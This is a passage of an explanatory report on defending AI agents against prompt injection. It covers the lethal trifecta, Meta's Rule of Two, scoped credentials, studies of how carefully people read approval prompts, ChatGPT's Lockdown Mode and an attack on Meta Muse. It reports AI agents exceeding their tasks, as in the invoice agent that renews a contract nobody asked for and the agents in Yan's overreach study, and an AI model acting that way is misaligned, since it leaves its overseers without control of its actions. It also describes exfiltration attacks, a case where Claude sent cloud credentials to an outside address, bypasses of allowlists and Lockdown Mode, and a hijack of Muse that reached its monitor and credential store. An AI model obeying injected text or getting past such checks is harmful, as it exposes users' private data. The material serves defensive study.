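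On the researchers' own benchmark of 6,733 runs, Agent-Sentry allowed 94.6 percent of legitimate runs and 9.5 percent of attacks after learning from all the same runs. After learning from only half of them, it allowed 79.6 percent of legitimate runs and 7.5 percent of attacks. On AgentDojo, it stopped over 96 percent of attacks and kept up to 98 percent of the agent's usefulness.

Agent-Sentry interferes with ordinary work much less than CaMeL or FIDES did with their policies enabled, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks will be blocked. An attack can succeed if it follows the same pattern as a legitimate task, and in the Slack tests 18.6 percent of attacks got through even after Agent-Sentry had learned from every run. Sequeira and colleagues designed it for agents with a specific purpose, such as banking. An office assistant gets a much wider range of requests, so more of its legitimate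 work would be unfamiliar to Agent-Sentry.

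## Limits on tools, approvals and outgoing connections

Most commercial assistants do not label data by origin the way CaMeL and FIDES do. A company can still limit the harm a misled assistant causes by choosing the assistant's tools carefully, requiring a person's approval for serious actions and restricting where the assistant can send data. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits so that no wording in an email can switch them off.

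### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, because together they make data theft possible. A mailbox supplies the first two by itself, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it.

Vendors usually respond to such thefts by blocking the route by which data left the affected product. That does not protect users who combine tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to other services. One tool may read the mailbox while another fetches web pages, and neither supplier controls the combination. Sometimes a single tool is enough for a theft, as with GitHub's MCP tool, which could read public posts by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

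Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check on its actions.

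The main difference is in the last property. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft. For example, it applies to the calendar invitation that made Gemini open a user's windows, which his trifecta does not cover.

The Rule of Two misses other cases. Suppose the furniture maker has a bot that reads public comments and posts notices on the company's website, but has no access to private data. The bot has only two of the properties, but a malicious comment might still make it announce a false product recall. Willison, posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), objected that Meta's diagram marked this combination as "safe". The rule would forbid this bot if Meta counted the website as a sensitive system, but then almost anything an agent can change would count as sensitive, and the rule would forbid nearly every agent that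 reads outside text and acts.

Meta designed the rule to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and does not claim that it prevents all harm. An agent that follows the rule may still give the user false information.

The rule applies to one session at a time, so stored memory can undermine it. An agent could read strangers' mail in one session, then use its sending tools in a new session that starts with an empty context. If it keeps notes between the two, those notes may carry a stranger's text into the second session. Splitting the work this way is safe only if the software clears the notes or keeps treating them as untrusted.

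### From summarising email to sending it

The table applies both tests to assistants that the furniture maker might use.

| Assistant | Untrusted input | Private data | Outgoing channel or power to act | Has the trifecta? | Breaks the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises mail as plain text | Yes | Yes | None | No | No |
| Summarises mail and displays outside pictures | Yes | Yes | Picture requests | Yes | Yes |
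| Summarises mail and deletes junk | Yes | Yes | Deletion | No | Yes |
| Summarises and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Email to anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Posts public notices, without private data | Yes | No | Public posts | No | No |

The plain-text summariser passes both tests, although a malicious email could still make its summary wrong. It would fail if it displayed pictures, because requesting a picture can send data out, even if the developer never meant to give it a way to send anything. EchoLeak used this kind of picture request.

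An assistant that sends mail needs a new restriction, and Meta describes three options using an imaginary Email-Bot as an example. First, the assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, but at the furniture maker this would exclude every new customer. Second, it could work without real private data, which is suitable for testing but not for office work. Third, it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The third option fits the company best, though an attacker may take over a trusted supplier's account.

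An assistant that can reply only to the person who wrote can still leak data, because in an attack that person is the attacker. A stranger could ask for a supplier's price agreement and receive it in the reply. The company could have the assistant answer each stranger in a separate session that contains the stranger's email and the public price list, but no other mail.

### Permissions and passwords

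Permission to use a service should not include permission to do everything the service allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

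OpenAI recommends granting the agent access separately for each task. The software first creates a token, which is a piece of data that proves permission, for the task and the person who requested it. It then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service and action. For example, an agent checking invoices might be allowed to read purchase orders for an hour, and would need a new grant to pay anyone.

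Starting with read-only access is a simpler version of the same principle. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that users of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only access prevents damage to the files, but it still lets the assistant read sensitive records. OpenAI points out that a later check on outgoing mail cannot undo that reading. The assistant may still reveal what it has read by another route.

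Permissions can also become too broad without anyone changing them. An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. OpenAI advises companies to block such new actions until the person responsible has reviewed them. Anthropic notes that a tool running on someone else's server can change at any time after the user approves it.

Passwords and access keys need stricter treatment, because an attacker who obtains them no longer needs the assistant. In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. Because the user supplied the instructions, making this a direct prompt injection, a filter for departures from the user's wishes would not have detected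 it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the attack.

Keeping credentials away from the model avoids this particular theft. A separate program can store the password and attach it to permitted requests, so the model never sees it. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs the agent's code. The virtual machine gets a limited token for the session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

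Hiding credentials from an assistant does not prevent misuse during the session. An attacker who controls an assistant with an open connection to a bank can try to use that connection without knowing the password, so the bank or the software between it and the assistant still has to limit payments.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, so its protection depends on whether people read what they approve. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 percent. These rates alone are weak evidence that people approve without reading, since most requests are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they give a plan more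 thought than a single command.

Anthropic then tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that the check had allowed.

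Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. Even with a generous allowance for the test setting, people missed most of the dangerous commands. The automated check also let 116 of them through.

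People may overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7 percent believed they read them carefully. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these requests.

The wording of approval prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

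These results come from programming, but in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without a software background, who are closer to the furniture maker's staff. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

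Standing rules gave the weakest protection, even though people set them before they are busy. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions while busy. In this group, 148 of the agent's 245 attempts to exceed its task (60 percent) succeeded, and participants had approved 133 of those. The group asked to approve each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the attempts.

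That group still did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because it saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language. The comparison is loose because the actions were less obviously dangerous and the agent exceeded its task without any attacker. An injected email could also give a convincing reason for the action, which might make people approve it more often.

The evidence favours a few clear prompts over many technical ones. OpenAI recommends showing what the proposed action would do, what it would affect and where any data would go. The furniture maker's employee would learn almost nothing from a request to use Gmail, but could notice the attack if the prompt showed that the assistant was about to email a supplier's price agreement to an address the company had never used.

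Fixed limits can make most permission prompts unnecessary. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox with no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge technical commands, and it advises administrators to set limits that are always on.

### Permitted destinations and remote content

NVIDIA's red team considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites. A list of permitted destinations can block them, but each entry may allow more than its author intended.

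Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The software allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats permitting an address as granting access to every function available there, which is a better way to review such a list than asking whether the site's owner is trustworthy.

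Lists of permitted sources also go out of date. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on an assistant from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. The assistant's list of permitted image sources included an expired domain, which researchers registered and used to receive customers' contact details. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on links from its agent.

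To prevent leaks through web addresses, Claude's chat assistant opens only exact addresses that the user has typed or its search tool has returned. It could also follow links on pages it had already opened until 2026, when Anthropic removed that exception after the researcher Ayush Paul used a series of such links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. OpenAI's agents automatically open an address only if it is already publicly indexed, so they would not automatically open one newly made to carry someone's private data.

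A block on remote images has to cover every place that displays text written by the assistant, not just the chat window. In May 2026, Willison reported on a leak from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The emails could include remote images, and opening such an email sent data to the attacker, including links that gave access to the user's files.

### Stopping an assistant and cancelling its access

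If these limits fail, the company needs to stop the assistant and cancel its access, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid token that it can keep using. Cancelling the token does not stop work that has already begun. OpenAI advises companies to practise both operations before giving agents much freedom, and to check that the other services have stopped.

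Investigators also need the linked records described earlier, including any approvals. OpenAI recommends logging references to sensitive content instead of copying all of it, to avoid filling the log with private material. Records and revocation can shorten an attack that lasts several days, such as one that depends on a poisoned memory, but they can't retrieve data that has already left.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

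OpenAI offers many of these limits as a single optional setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal and small business accounts. The company initially described it as unnecessary for most users.

According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

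- web browsing uses only stored copies of pages
- ChatGPT may not display pictures in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online, are off
- code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, cannot use the network
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis

When ChatGPT reads stored pages, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server has no request to record. Lockdown Mode would have removed the channels used in both attacks on ChatGPT described earlier, because ShadowLeak depended on Deep Research and AgentFlayer on an image.

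For connected apps on personal and small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services, and any changes to them, where these conflict with its protections. In larger workplaces, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises administrators to allow an action that changes something in an app only if they are sure an attacker will not see the result. Adding a comment to a document, for example, could reveal private data if an outsider can open the document. Read-only actions are less likely to leak data, but they can still retrieve the data an attacker wants.

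Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI does not promise that the mode prevents every leak, and names connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. The mode also does not stop injected instructions from reaching the model, so an uploaded file could still cause a false answer.

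The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security firm Check Point used another ChatGPT feature to bypass Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

Willison approves of the design because its restrictions do not depend on an AI model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop someone determined to steal data. Those settings provide some protection, including a sandbox and checks on web addresses, but OpenAI would probably not need a stricter mode if it could guarantee that the defaults prevent theft.

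### Meta Muse and an attack on its isolation

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can read and send email, fill in forms and make purchases, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. An agent like this has all the properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs supervision or another reliable check.

Meta (2026) gives each user's agent, Muse, its own virtual machine in the cloud, which also holds that person's data. A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same machine. The system isolates Sentinel from Muse, and nothing Muse does should reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. Passwords and payment details stay in a protected store, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Muse also asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do.

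Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that too many requests would lead people to approve them by reflex, so Muse can carry out lower-risk actions that the user has already authorised.

Meta designed these limits on the assumption that an attacker might control the agent. *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security firm NebuSec tested that assumption in November with a malicious web page. When Muse opened the page, the researchers could copy and alter the user's conversations and stored memories without triggering an approval prompt.

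They then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in browser with one in the Linux kernel to take over the user's whole virtual machine. This gave them access to the saved files, the stored credentials and Sentinel. They did not reach the underlying shared server or other users' machines. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. The demonstration did not involve real users' data.

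The result resembles the attack on the Pixel 9, where a flaw in a confined program and another in the kernel were enough to control the phone. Muse's monitor and credential store were separate from the agent, but all three relied on the same kernel. If the monitor and credentials had been on a different machine, an attacker would probably have needed at least one more flaw to reach them. The attack did not cross the boundary between users, which did not depend on that kernel.

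The theft of conversations is in some ways the more serious finding, because the researchers managed it before they had control of the machine. An attacker could get private data past a monitor meant to check all outgoing data without needing a kernel flaw. The demonstration required Muse to open the malicious page. An emailed link might lead an agent that researches things unasked to do so, but NebuSec's result does not show how often Muse would follow one.

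### The cost in usefulness

OpenAI's guide for companies largely agrees with *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. Both recommend fixed limits outside the model, narrow access and human approval for serious actions. Both also allow for filters and model-based checks as extra layers. OpenAI states that a model's advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

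The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI differ on what to do when an agent needs a dangerous combination of properties. The Frontier Model Forum uses the trifecta and the Rule of Two, and suggests removing one of the properties where the risk is high. OpenAI asks how much an agent can complete before an independent decision is needed, and puts limits as close as possible to the potential harm. For instance, a payment system should itself refuse amounts above a threshold. OpenAI's approach allows more useful agents, but a company has to find every route to the harm. Removing private data or the outgoing channel also protects against routes that nobody has thought of.

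The two documents also differ in how much they rely on approvals. OpenAI makes independent approval part of its basic design. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it too, but warns that approvals may create an "illusion of oversight" if people click through requests. The experiments with real users support that warning, at least when requests are frequent.

OpenAI already recommends credentials that expire after a task, while the Frontier Model Forum lists permissions that adapt to each step as an open research problem. The Forum's example is an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. The user must either renew the agent's permission for each run or give it standing access to a mailbox that anyone can send messages to.

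Both acknowledge that such limits make agents less useful. OpenAI adds that excessive restrictions may drive employees to tools their company does not control, which could make its data less safe. How much usefulness is lost depends on the limit. An inbox summary is almost as useful without external images, and the furniture maker would lose little if its assistant could send mail to registered suppliers but only prepare drafts for everyone else. Users lose much more with Lockdown Mode, because it removes Deep Research and live browsing, which are reasons many people pay for ChatGPT.

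These rules are hardest to apply to background work. Meta concedes that the Rule of Two fits badly where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An assistant that sorts mail overnight can leave a reply to a customer as a draft for someone to approve in the morning, but the customer then waits as long as they would have without the assistant.
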